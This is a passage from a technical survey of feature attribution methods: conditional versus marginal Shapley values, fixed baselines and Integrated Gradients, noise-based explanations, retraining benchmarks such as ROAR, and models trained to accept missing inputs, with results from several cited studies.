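mean μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S) and covariance Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR,

where the subscripts S and R pick out the entries for the kept and removed inputs. For two standardised inputs with correlation 0.9, keeping x1 = 1 means drawing x2 from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and variance 0.19.

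Many real inputs are skewed. A Gaussian copula handles this by converting each input to a normal scale according to its rank in the data, drawing replacements there with the Gaussian formula, and converting them back. It preserves the shape of each input's own distribution but still assumes that the relations between inputs are Gaussian on the converted scale.

Generative methods make fewer assumptions. One fits a decision tree for each set S of kept inputs, uses it to group records by those inputs, and draws replacements from the records in the same leaf as x. Another, VAEAC, is a single neural network trained to fill in artificially masked values, and it can handle any set of missing inputs.

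The second family uses regression instead of sampling. Because the conditional mean minimises squared error, a regression trained to predict f(x) from the kept inputs alone approximates v(S). An analyst can train a separate regression for each set of kept inputs, or 2^d − 2 regressions for d inputs, or train one surrogate for all the sets. The surrogate receives the kept values, zeros in place of the removed ones, and a mask marking which inputs were kept. Training on every mask for every record quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 records with 16 inputs make more than 65 million training rows. Neural surrogates are therefore trained on randomly drawn masks. Neither approach needs to run the original model on artificial inputs, because the training targets are its outputs on real records.

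Separate regressions can now also be done without training new models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of examples and some new rows, TabPFN predicts the new rows' targets in a single pass. For each S, Olsen and Christensen estimate v(S) by giving TabPFN the columns in S, with the explained model's outputs as the target.

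### How accurate the estimates are

Olsen and colleagues measured the errors on simulated data, for which the conditional distribution was known. They used eight Gaussian inputs, with correlations between neighbouring inputs of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and fitted models ranging from linear ones to curves with interactions. Each method had 1,000 training records and explained 250 predictions. When the inputs were correlated, the Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most settings, as expected, since the data met their assumptions. Marginal replacement did well at zero correlation but was often the worst method at high correlation. On skewed data with heavy tails, the Gaussian method lost its advantage, and VAEAC generally came second to a method that assumed the correct distribution.

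For real data nobody knows the true conditional Shapley values. The usual score is the average squared gap between the model's full output f(x) and the estimate of v(S), taken over all sets and test records. Even a perfect estimate would leave a gap, because the kept inputs don't determine the output. The size of that unavoidable part is unknown but the same for every method, so differences between scores are meaningful and their absolute size is not. Olsen and Christensen reused the datasets, models and scores of the 2023 study and added TabPFN. Lower scores are better:

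| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
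| Neural surrogate, Olsen and colleagues' design | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Neural surrogate, Frye and colleagues' design | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| TabPFN, separate, best variant | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, where measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, every conditional method in the table came much closer to the conditional values than marginal replacement did. When correlations are weaker, a poor estimator can erase the whole advantage of conditional replacement. On the Adult census data, both neural surrogates were further from the conditional values than marginal replacement was.

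TabPFN did best on Abalone and Diabetes, where the explained models are smooth functions. Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions on the other two datasets, where the explained models are built from trees. That description is fair for Adult, but on Wine random forests improved on marginal replacement by 0.074, while the best TabPFN variant improved on it by only 0.016. Both studies recommend choosing a regression that resembles the explained model, including any jumps in its output.

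TabPFN's clearest advantage is speed. On an eight-input version of the abalone data, it took about four minutes on a GPU and scored 1.142, while VAEAC took nearly 12 hours on a CPU and scored 1.180. On Adult, which has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 subsets of inputs, a single-pass variant took 11 hours, while the boosted trees took 35 days of CPU time.

These comparisons take the conditional values as the truth, so they cannot show that marginal replacement is the wrong target. The scores also don't measure the uncertainty of a particular credit. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for an input's importance over a whole dataset. In simulations with 500 records, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. This was an easy case, with independent Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian copula.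 If the assumed copula is the wrong type, the intervals centre on the wrong value, but Gnasso proves a bound on this error that shrinks as the assumed copula approaches the true one.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither kind of replacement is right in general and that the application should decide. They work with linear models, f(x) = βx + b, for which the difference can be written out in full. Since the average output of a linear model is its output at the average input, v(S) requires only the conditional means. For Gaussian inputs these are

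E[ X | x_S ] = μ + M_S (x − μ),

where the matrix M_S leaves the kept inputs' deviations from their means unchanged and predicts the removed inputs' deviations from them, using the coefficients Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ from above. In condensed form, the conditional Shapley values are then

φ_i = β T_i (x − μ), where T_i is the average of M_{S∪{i}} − M_S over all orders,

and S is the set of inputs that come before i. With uncorrelated inputs, this reduces to the marginal value β_i(x_i − μ_i). The matrices T_i do not depend on x, so a computer has to go through the exponentially many sets only once, after which each new explanation takes a few multiplications.

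Chen and colleagues compute Shapley values for f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), drawing replacements that fit the inputs that are kept. Every input has mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the credits are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, the credits are 1, 2.45 and 2.55. The correlation brings the credits for x2 and x3 closer together, although their coefficients are still 2 and 3.

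Chen and colleagues' case for marginal replacement concerns a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result follows almost directly from the formula for the marginal Shapley value, β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is exactly how much the log odds fall when input i is set to its mean. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The test also leaves out any changes that would follow in the applicant's other circumstances.

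One study illustrates the case for conditional replacement with a biologist who cares about the disease rather than the model. The researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true causes at every point in the list than ranking by marginal values. When the Lasso had picked a correlated gene in place of the true one, conditional replacement could still give the true gene credit.

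An Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs, achieved similar results with marginal Shapley values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional matrices took six hours on a laptop. For linear models, a researcher who wants to spread credit over correlated inputs can therefore do it faster by training a different model, but an auditor can't do this when explaining a model someone else has already trained.

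## The case for a fixed reference value or random noise

Defenders of marginal and conditional replacement disagree about which distribution is right, but both sides expect to settle it by arguing from first principles. Other researchers think there is nothing to settle because they share Merrick and Taly's view that the reference is part of the question. The analyst should therefore state the reference rather than try to discover it, in their view.

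A fixed reference value works best when it has a clear meaning. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks that simulate physical systems. In a model of spreading heat, zero means no heat, so a region's credit is its contribution compared with having no heat there. In a model of fluid seeping through a porous material, the input is the material's permeability, so setting a region to zero turns it into an impermeable obstacle.

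Computing v(S) with a fixed baseline b also takes only one run of the model for each set S and requires no data or estimate of a distribution. Two analysts who use the same b get the same v(S).

### Integrated Gradients

The best-known method built on a fixed baseline is Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017. It uses the model's gradient, ∂f/∂x_i, which measures how fast the output changes with input i.

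The gradient at the input can mislead because a model's output often levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993, up from 0 at x = 0, but the gradient there is only 0.034, which makes the input look almost irrelevant. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, observed the same effect in Inception V4, an image classifier. As they blended from a baseline image to a photograph, the output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

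Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( b + α(x − b) ) dα.

The model receives the baseline at α = 0 and the actual input at α = 1. In between, every input value has moved the same fraction of the way from the baseline to the actual input. In the one-input example, the formula gives 0.993, which is the full change in the output.

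The credits always add up to f(x) − f(b). To see why, let g(α) be the model's output at the point α along the line from b to x. By the chain rule, its slope g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (x_i − b_i) ∂f/∂x_i, and integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b). Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, for which Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 points. If the approximate credits don't add up to f(x) − f(b), the sum needs more points. This check can't be used to judge the choice of b, because the identity holds for every baseline.

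### Inputs that match the baseline

The factor (x_i − b_i) is zero whenever an input equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets zero attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, the attribution map for a photograph of a killer whale fails to highlight the animal's black parts. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

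They describe a similar problem in medical data. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, the reading equals its baseline value, so the method attributes none of the patient's high predicted risk to it.

Baseline blindness affects Shapley values as well as gradient methods. If b_i = x_i, replacing input i changes nothing, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S and the input's Shapley value is zero. Lundberg and Lee made this one of the conditions that an attribution should satisfy and called it "missingness". The zero is correct as a comparison with the baseline, because a pixel that is black in both images can't explain why the model treats them differently. But few people want to know how a photograph differs from a black image, and the zero misleads those who read the map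 as showing which pixels the classifier used.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several other baselines for images. One gives each pixel the valid value furthest from its own, so that no pixel matches its baseline. But this baseline still contains a lot of information about the original, since a dark whale in pale water becomes a white whale in black water. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the attribution map favours edges and fine texture over smooth surfaces.

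### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi make a more formal case for a fixed baseline. Their method, Baseline Shapley, applies the Shapley formula to v(S) = f(x_S, b). Its main advantage is that Shapley's conditions on v translate into conditions on the model. For example, if the model ignores an input, replacing that input never changes v, so the input gets zero credit. This is the case for the seven measurements that their diabetes model doesn't use.

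A fixed baseline also keeps each input's credit the same when models with separate inputs are added together. Suppose almost all the data consist of the records (1,1) and (1,2), in equal numbers, and we want to explain one rare record, (5,5). Conditional replacement gives y a credit of 22.5 in a model that takes only y and outputs y², and gives x a credit of 4 in a model that takes only x and outputs x. In the combined model x + y², each input gets 13.25, because either value is enough to identify the rare record. With the baseline (1,1), y gets 24 and x gets 4, whether the models are separate or combined.

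Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi compare methods using conditions that economists developed for sharing costs. One is demand monotonicity: if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it should not lower that input's credit. Another is proportionality: if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, credits should be proportional to the inputs' values. Two small models show the difference, both with a baseline of zero:

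| Model | Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of gloves, min(x1, x2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Pairs of gloves, min(x1, x2) | (3, 2) | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Excess over a threshold, max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the glove model, x1 is the number of left gloves and x2 the number of right gloves. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to whichever kind is scarcer. With two right gloves, raising the number of left gloves from one to three produces an extra pair but reduces the left gloves' credit from 1 to 0, which violates demand monotonicity. Baseline Shapley violates proportionality in the threshold model, where it splits the credit equally because neither input exceeds the threshold alone.

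Sundararajan and Najmi support Baseline Shapley with a uniqueness theorem. They also point out that Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, which rules out models such as tree ensembles. These are reasons to prefer one formula over another once someone has chosen a baseline, but none of the theorem's conditions determines what the baseline should be.

### Averaging over many baselines

An analyst who can't justify a single baseline can average over many. Sundararajan and Najmi define Random Baseline Shapley as the average of Baseline Shapley over baselines drawn from a distribution. If the baselines are drawn from the data, the result is the Shapley value under marginal replacement, so marginal replacement averages many single-baseline comparisons.

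In the example of two door sensors that always agree, eight in ten baselines are (1,1), which matches the input, so both sensors get zero credit. The other two are (0,0) and give each sensor 0.5. The average for each sensor is 0.1, the marginal value found earlier. For explaining why the model treats this door differently from a closed one, 0.5 is more useful, because most of the baselines in the average are also open doors.

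Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, averages Integrated Gradients in the same way, drawing both the baseline and the point α at random. This reduces baseline blindness, since few baselines will match the input at any particular pixel, but it doesn't always remove it. For a linear model with coefficients β_i, the average credit is β_i(x_i − E[b_i]), so an input equal to the average baseline still gets no credit. If the baselines are uniform noise, this happens to mid-grey pixels.

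Averaging can also introduce errors. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), expected gradients with baselines from the training data often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. The analyst still has to choose a distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging has only postponed the problem.

### Noise as a stand-in for ignorance

Random noise seems to avoid the need to choose a fixed reference value. The argument is that if nothing is known about a removed input, every possible value should get equal weight. Sundararajan and Najmi note that an early method for explaining individual predictions with Shapley values assumed uniform, independent inputs. An auditor who has a model but not its training data can still use uniform noise.

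Which distribution gives every value equal weight depends on the scale of measurement. If income can be anything from $1 to $1 million, a uniform draw of income exceeds $500,000 half the time, while a uniform draw of its logarithm gives an income below $1,000 half the time. Each spreads the probability evenly on its own scale, and knowing nothing about the income is no reason to prefer either.

Gaussian noise also requires choosing a centre and a spread. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss a version centred on the original image. With a small spread, the noise hides little of the image. As the spread grows, with values restricted to the valid range, the baseline approaches uniform noise.

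Rate-distortion explanations, which Jan Macdonald and colleagues proposed in 2019, use noise to find the part of an input that is sufficient for the model's output. The name comes from information theory, where rate-distortion theory studies how far a message can be compressed for a given amount of error. Here the rate is the number of inputs kept, and the distortion is the change in the output when the rest are random. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, write a later version of the search as

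S* = the set S with |S| ≤ k that minimises dist( v(N), v(S) ),

where k is the number of inputs allowed, dist is a measure of distance and v(N) is the original output. The smallest k that brings the distance within a tolerance ε gives the smallest ε-sufficient set.

Matching the average output doesn't guarantee a steady output, because large swings can cancel out. A stricter measure of distortion is the average squared change, which splits into two parts:

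E[ (f(x) − f(x_S, R))² ] = ( f(x) − v(S) )² + Var( f(x_S, R) ).

This is small only if the average output is right and the output varies little from one draw of noise to the next. If it is small when all but a few pixels are random, it seems natural to conclude that the classifier needed only those few.

There are too many sets to try them all. Wäldchen and colleagues note that even approximating the smallest one is NP-hard for networks with two or more layers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore use numerical optimisers to look for a good set.

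### Shapes that noise creates

It can be wrong to conclude that the kept pixels were the classifier's evidence, because noise around them can give them a meaning they did not have in the original image. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with an all-black image. Keeping a cat-shaped region and filling the rest with uniform noise produces a black cat against a background of static, which a classifier detects as a cat. The original pixels were all identical and contained no evidence of a cat, so the cat comes entirely from the choice of which pixels to keep.

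Such an outline almost always remains visible under independent noise. If pixels have 256 grey levels, about 96% of uniform draws are more than ten levels lighter than black, so nearly all the noise pixels along the cat's edge will be visibly lighter than the cat. Averaging over many draws does not help, because the outline is in the same place in every draw.

An optimiser can find a cat-shaped set of pixels that nobody would choose by accident. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) reproduces rate-distortion explanations for a photograph of a bird. Four optimisers searched for the smallest set of pixels that would preserve the classification "bird" when the other pixels were randomised. All four produced a mask that draws a bird's head that is not in the photograph. A sensitivity map of the same photograph, which uses gradients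 instead of noise, does not show this head.

This is a single photograph, but four optimisers agree, which suggests that the fault lies in the objective they minimised. The masks do well on that objective because they keep few pixels and preserve the output. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta compare the mechanism to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Masks that produce the invented head also score well on tests that obscure part of an image and measure the change in the output. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta note that masks optimised in this way far outperform other methods on such tests.

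They argue that conditional replacement would prevent the effect, because the pixels around a black region would probably be black too and the outline would disappear. Marginal replacement is less effective, because a black patch pasted onto a random photograph is as unrelated to its surroundings as one pasted onto static, although some photographs will happen to hide its edges. A fixed baseline hides the outline only where its colour matches the kept pixels. The cat and the bird are therefore evidence against any filler that ignores the kept pixels, and noise is the worst case because it contrasts with almost everything.

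The problem should be smaller for Shapley values because they average over many sets of pixels, and a randomly scattered set seldom forms the shape of a head. Noise is also easier to defend when inputs depend less on their neighbours. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta point out that a random arrangement of pieces in Connect Four can still be a valid position, whereas random pixels almost never form a valid image.

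### Stating the baseline

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions ought to change when the baseline does, and call this dependence "the correct behaviour". They consider it a failure only if researchers do not say which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the one true attribution.

In their ten-item reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state the baseline or, if they average over several, the distribution and the number of samples. For example, a report on an image classifier might specify that the baseline is a copy of the input blurred with a Gaussian filter 30 pixels wide. Authors should also say whether they replace removed inputs using a marginal, conditional or fixed rule. Sarpong and Commey add that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices.

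Reporting the baseline makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't make the comparison worthwhile. Zero is still a poor baseline for blood sugar even when it is reported, and Sarpong and Commey themselves consider a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. Reporting also doesn't remove artefacts. Even if someone described the uniform noise around the black cat exactly, the classifier would still detect a cat that was never in the image.

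Stiller and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline can matter by calculating Shapley values for two simulated systems, using either zero or the average value of each input field as the baseline. One system was the porous material described above, and the other was a substance that diffuses through a material while partly sticking to it. Each input had 1,024 cells, and they explained the prediction at three points for each of 30 test inputs. The maps from the two baselines did not agree, with a median correlation of −0.24 for the porous material and −0.02 for the diffusing substance.

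In the porous material, for example, a zero baseline makes every removed cell block the flow, so the credit concentrates in the cells around the point being explained, which control whether any fluid reaches it. With the average as the baseline, fluid can pass through removed cells, and the whole field contributes. When a quantity's average is close to zero, as in some of the heat simulations, the two baselines are nearly the same.

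A standard measure of quality did not reveal the difference. Stiller and colleagues scored each attribution by how well the summed credits of the kept cells predicted the model's output over 10,000 random sets of kept cells, where 1 is a perfect score. For the porous material, their own method, a network trained to predict Shapley values, scored 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the average. For the diffusing substance, it scored 0.994 with zero and 0.915 with the average. They conclude that the baseline makes no meaningful difference to this score. This is expected because the test fills the removed cells with the same baseline that produced the credits, so two maps can both score well while disagreeing about which cells matter.

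Stiller and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline with every attribution. They use zero by default because it is the easiest to interpret, but advise using an average where zero is not a physically valid value, as with permeability or density, or where it would contradict the boundary conditions. Researchers who switch off activations inside a network face the same choice between zero and the average. In deletion tests, the choice of baseline can change which attribution method ranks first.

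## The case for models that accept missing inputs

Every replacement discussed so far exists because the model needs a complete input. Some researchers think the dispute over replacements arises only from this requirement. A classifier normally learns from whole photographs or whole records, so nothing in its training determines what it should output when part of one is missing. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta propose training the value function directly. If the training process hides inputs at random and marks them as hidden, v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S.

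Suppose a classifier is trained with inputs hidden at random, independently of the data. Training minimises the usual loss, the average of −log g(y | x_S), where g is the model's predicted probability and x_S is the visible inputs. The best possible output is then p(y | x_S), the true probability of the outcome given those inputs. Conditional replacement gives an optimal classifier the same v(S), which surrogates can estimate, but a model trained with hidden inputs handles the gaps itself and never has to process an invented record.

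### Connect Four with hidden colours

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta trained neural networks to play it with some of the pieces' colours hidden. The input consisted of three grids of zeros and ones, one for each player's pieces and one for the open squares. To hide a piece's colour, they set its entry to zero in both players' grids. The grid of open squares still showed where the pieces were, so the network could always make a legal move.

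The agents learned by playing against themselves. At every turn, the program drew a hiding rate at random and hid that share of the colours. The rate was always zero for the full-information agent, up to 50% for a second agent, PI-50, and up to 100% for a third, PI-100. Each agent then played 1,000 games at each of three difficulty levels against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue. Their win rates were:

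| Simulations allowed to the opponent | Full information | PI-50 | PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.660 | 0.469 |
| 2,000 | 0.910 | 0.497 | 0.328 |

Training with hidden colours clearly weakened the agents' play, but the researchers still could not beat PI-50. In a game between two perfect players, PI-50 preferred the best move on 39 of 41 turns, as many as the full-information agent, while PI-100 did so on 29. PI-50 also handled missing information much better than the full-information agent, whose play fell towards the random level as more colours were hidden. PI-50 played better than random even with every colour hidden.

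To explain a move, the researchers defined v(S) as the probability that the network gives to that move when it receives only the colours in S. They could then estimate Shapley values by revealing colours in random order, without any replacement values. About 26,500 samples per piece were enough to estimate a value to within 0.01 with 99% probability. Since PI-50 had never trained with more than half the colours hidden, they used only orders in which at least half the colours came before the piece being scored. With this restriction, the credits no longer add up to v(N) − v(∅).

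The test used 500 positions in which the agent's confidence in a winning move was at least 90%. The correct explanation was defined as the three pieces that the move would complete into a line. Generally, at least two of these pieces were among the three with the highest Shapley values in 75% or more of the positions. Including orders with fewer than half the colours visible made the results worse, even for PI-100, which had been trained on such boards. In many positions, PI-100's output became essentially random once more than half the colours were missing.

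Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta suggest that with so little information there may be no clearly best move, and that their training did too little to make the network spread its probabilities evenly when this happens. Besides exposing the model to missing inputs, training therefore needs an objective that defines a good answer when the model has little information. The classification loss above does this, but a reward for winning games does not. Wäldchen and colleagues propose giving models an "I don't know" option that scores better than a wrong answer.

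### A tournament between attribution methods

PI-50 was also used to compare attribution methods in games against each other. On each turn, a method received the full board and scored the colours by their importance to PI-50's preferred move. PI-50 then chose the move to play from a board that showed only the top-scoring half of the colours. The opposing side did the same with another method, and each pair of methods played 1,000 games.

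Three methods tied for first: DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values; Guided Backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient; and an optimiser that searched directly for a small set of colours that would preserve the move. The second group consisted of plain gradients and two methods that pass relevance scores backwards through the network, LRP and DeepTaylor. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worst.

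The tournament did not include the sampled Shapley values. In the test with winning lines, DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and plain gradients all found the correct pieces far more often than the sampled Shapley values did, although the sampled values have the firmest theoretical basis. The tournament is a keep-only test, so a method can do well by selecting colours that suffice for a good move, whether or not they were the reason for it. For example, the optimiser often chose pieces that suggested the winning move for some reason other than the line that move completed.

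### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had already added retraining to the deletion test. ROAR (remove and retrain) replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the average colour, in every training and test image. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. The fall cannot be caused by the average colour being unfamiliar, because the new networks have learned in training that it carries no information.

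Retraining made a large difference on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, was 76.68% accurate on intact images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better. Guided Backpropagation failed this test but shared first place in the Connect Four test, which measured what one particular agent needed to play well.

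The 63.53% figure also illustrates the main objection to retraining, which is that the new networks are different models from the original. They could recognise objects from a tenth of the pixels, and the original could not. Hooker and colleagues accept that they are not testing the original model, but argue that the results are still evidence about it. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't, either those pixels were not useful to the model or other pixels contain the same information.

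Duplicate information is a serious problem. In the example of the two matching coins and the model f = x1, a model retrained without x1 will read x2 and be right every time, so x1 will seem not to matter, even though the original model depended on it entirely. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing more and more inputs until accuracy drops suddenly. This would show that the coins are redundant, but not which one the original model used.

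A fall in accuracy can mislead too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent coins, where the label always equals the first coin's result. An accurate attribution marks whichever coin the model relies on, which may be the second. An attribution that always marks the first coin, regardless of which one the model uses, gets a better ROAR score because a model retrained without that coin can't learn the label.

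Song and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs. They blurred attribution maps, which cannot add information about the model, and repeated the test on three datasets. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring seems to have this effect because blurred maps remove connected areas. On a dataset of bird photographs, erasing one random rectangle covering half the image reduced retrained accuracy to 28%, compared with 71% when the same number of erased pixels were scattered. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022) add that a retrained network can learn to infer the class from the shape of the removed area.

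ROAR is therefore better evidence about a dataset than about a model, as *GANMEX* (2020) also concludes. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train five networks on each. *F-Fidelity* (2024) replaces full retraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, but this still changes the model.

### Training the model that people will use

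The objection is much weaker if the model was trained with missing inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) took this approach with text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They agree that when someone replaces words and an ordinary model's confidence falls, the replacement undoubtedly caused the fall, but they are concerned about what determines its size.

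Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces the word with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that token. The token never appeared in the classification data, so the output depends largely on the model's earlier training and on accidents such as its random starting weights, but readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data.

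Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words hidden. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. When words were missing, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. Once a model had trained with a given way of hiding words, it also no longer made much difference whether they were replaced with a special symbol, replaced with a vector of zeros, or deleted.

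Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training to any share of hidden words, from none to all, while leaving half of each batch of texts intact. They found no loss of accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, although some training runs on synthetic reasoning tasks failed to converge. With every word hidden, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary models fell short of that standard, and the new ones reached it. The method starts from language models trained to fill in hidden words, and the researchers leave extending it to models that generate text one word at a time to future work.

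Training a model to accept missing inputs ensures that the tested model is the one in use, but it may also change how the model works. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence. A simple random search found removals that lowered confidence by 56 points in an ordinary model but only 32 in one trained with masked words. They attribute the gap to the ordinary model's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. However, the mask-trained model may also have learned to use other evidence when words are missing, which would make the drop smaller too, and the scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

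In the matching-coins example, a problem remains even if training does not change the model's outputs on complete inputs. Suppose the new model outputs x1 whenever it receives x1, x2 if it receives only x2, and 1/2 if it receives neither. On complete inputs it computes f = x1 and does not use x2, yet x2 gets the same credit as under conditional replacement because the model uses x2 when x1 is missing. This credit is useful for understanding a medical model that will have to work with incomplete records, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether x2 affected a decision for which the model had both inputs.

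Training with missing inputs does not always avoid the choice of a reference distribution. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes networks that select a small part of their own input and learn to give the same prediction from that part alone. During training, the rest of the input must still be filled with a fixed baseline, values drawn conditionally on the selected part, or values that an adversary picks to change the prediction. Each choice trains the network to meet a different standard of sufficiency.

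### Leaving the model unchanged

An auditor usually has to explain a model that someone else has trained. Vision transformers can make this easier because they can process an image with patches missing. Jain and colleagues removed parts of an image by deleting the corresponding patches after position information had been added to them, and compared the results with those of a ResNet-50 that received black patches instead.

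They also trained a second copy of each network with half the patches missing. When patches were removed, the two ResNets reacted very differently, while the two transformers changed their predictions at about the same rate. Retraining the transformer therefore seems unnecessary, and testers can use the original model. This is the most direct answer to the "different model" objection, though two networks could change their predictions equally often and still rely on different patches.

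Jain and colleagues then used LIME, which switches regions of an image off in random combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs. They repeated this for the ResNet with eight filler colours, and the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones would. Removing the top-ranked regions changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast whether the ranking came from the ResNet, another network or a random ordering. The transformer's predictions changed clearly faster when the ranking was its own. Its explanations were also perfectly consistent across colours, but only because deleting a patch involves no colour. Some of the advantage comes from the architecture, since blacking out patches also disturbed the transformer less than the ResNet.

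However, a model built to accept missing inputs will not necessarily give sensible outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees and accepts missing values directly. On two of three medical datasets, leaving values missing shifted its predictions towards particular classes more than filling them with averages did.

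Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the network's scores without changing the network itself. If z is the list of scores that the network gives each class when parts of the input are missing, the corrected scores are Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the complete input as often as possible. For two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this correction often reduced the shift towards particular classes more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on brain scans.

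The measure of success for this correction compares only how often the model predicts each class before and after removal, so a model that found the right number of tumours in the wrong patients would get a perfect score. The correction's target is also questionable, because it pushes the output towards the original prediction even when the missing part was the reason for that prediction. It can do this only crudely, since it applies the same few numbers to every input, but a more flexible correction could hide the dependence that the removal test is meant to find.

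## Whether implausible inputs distort the result

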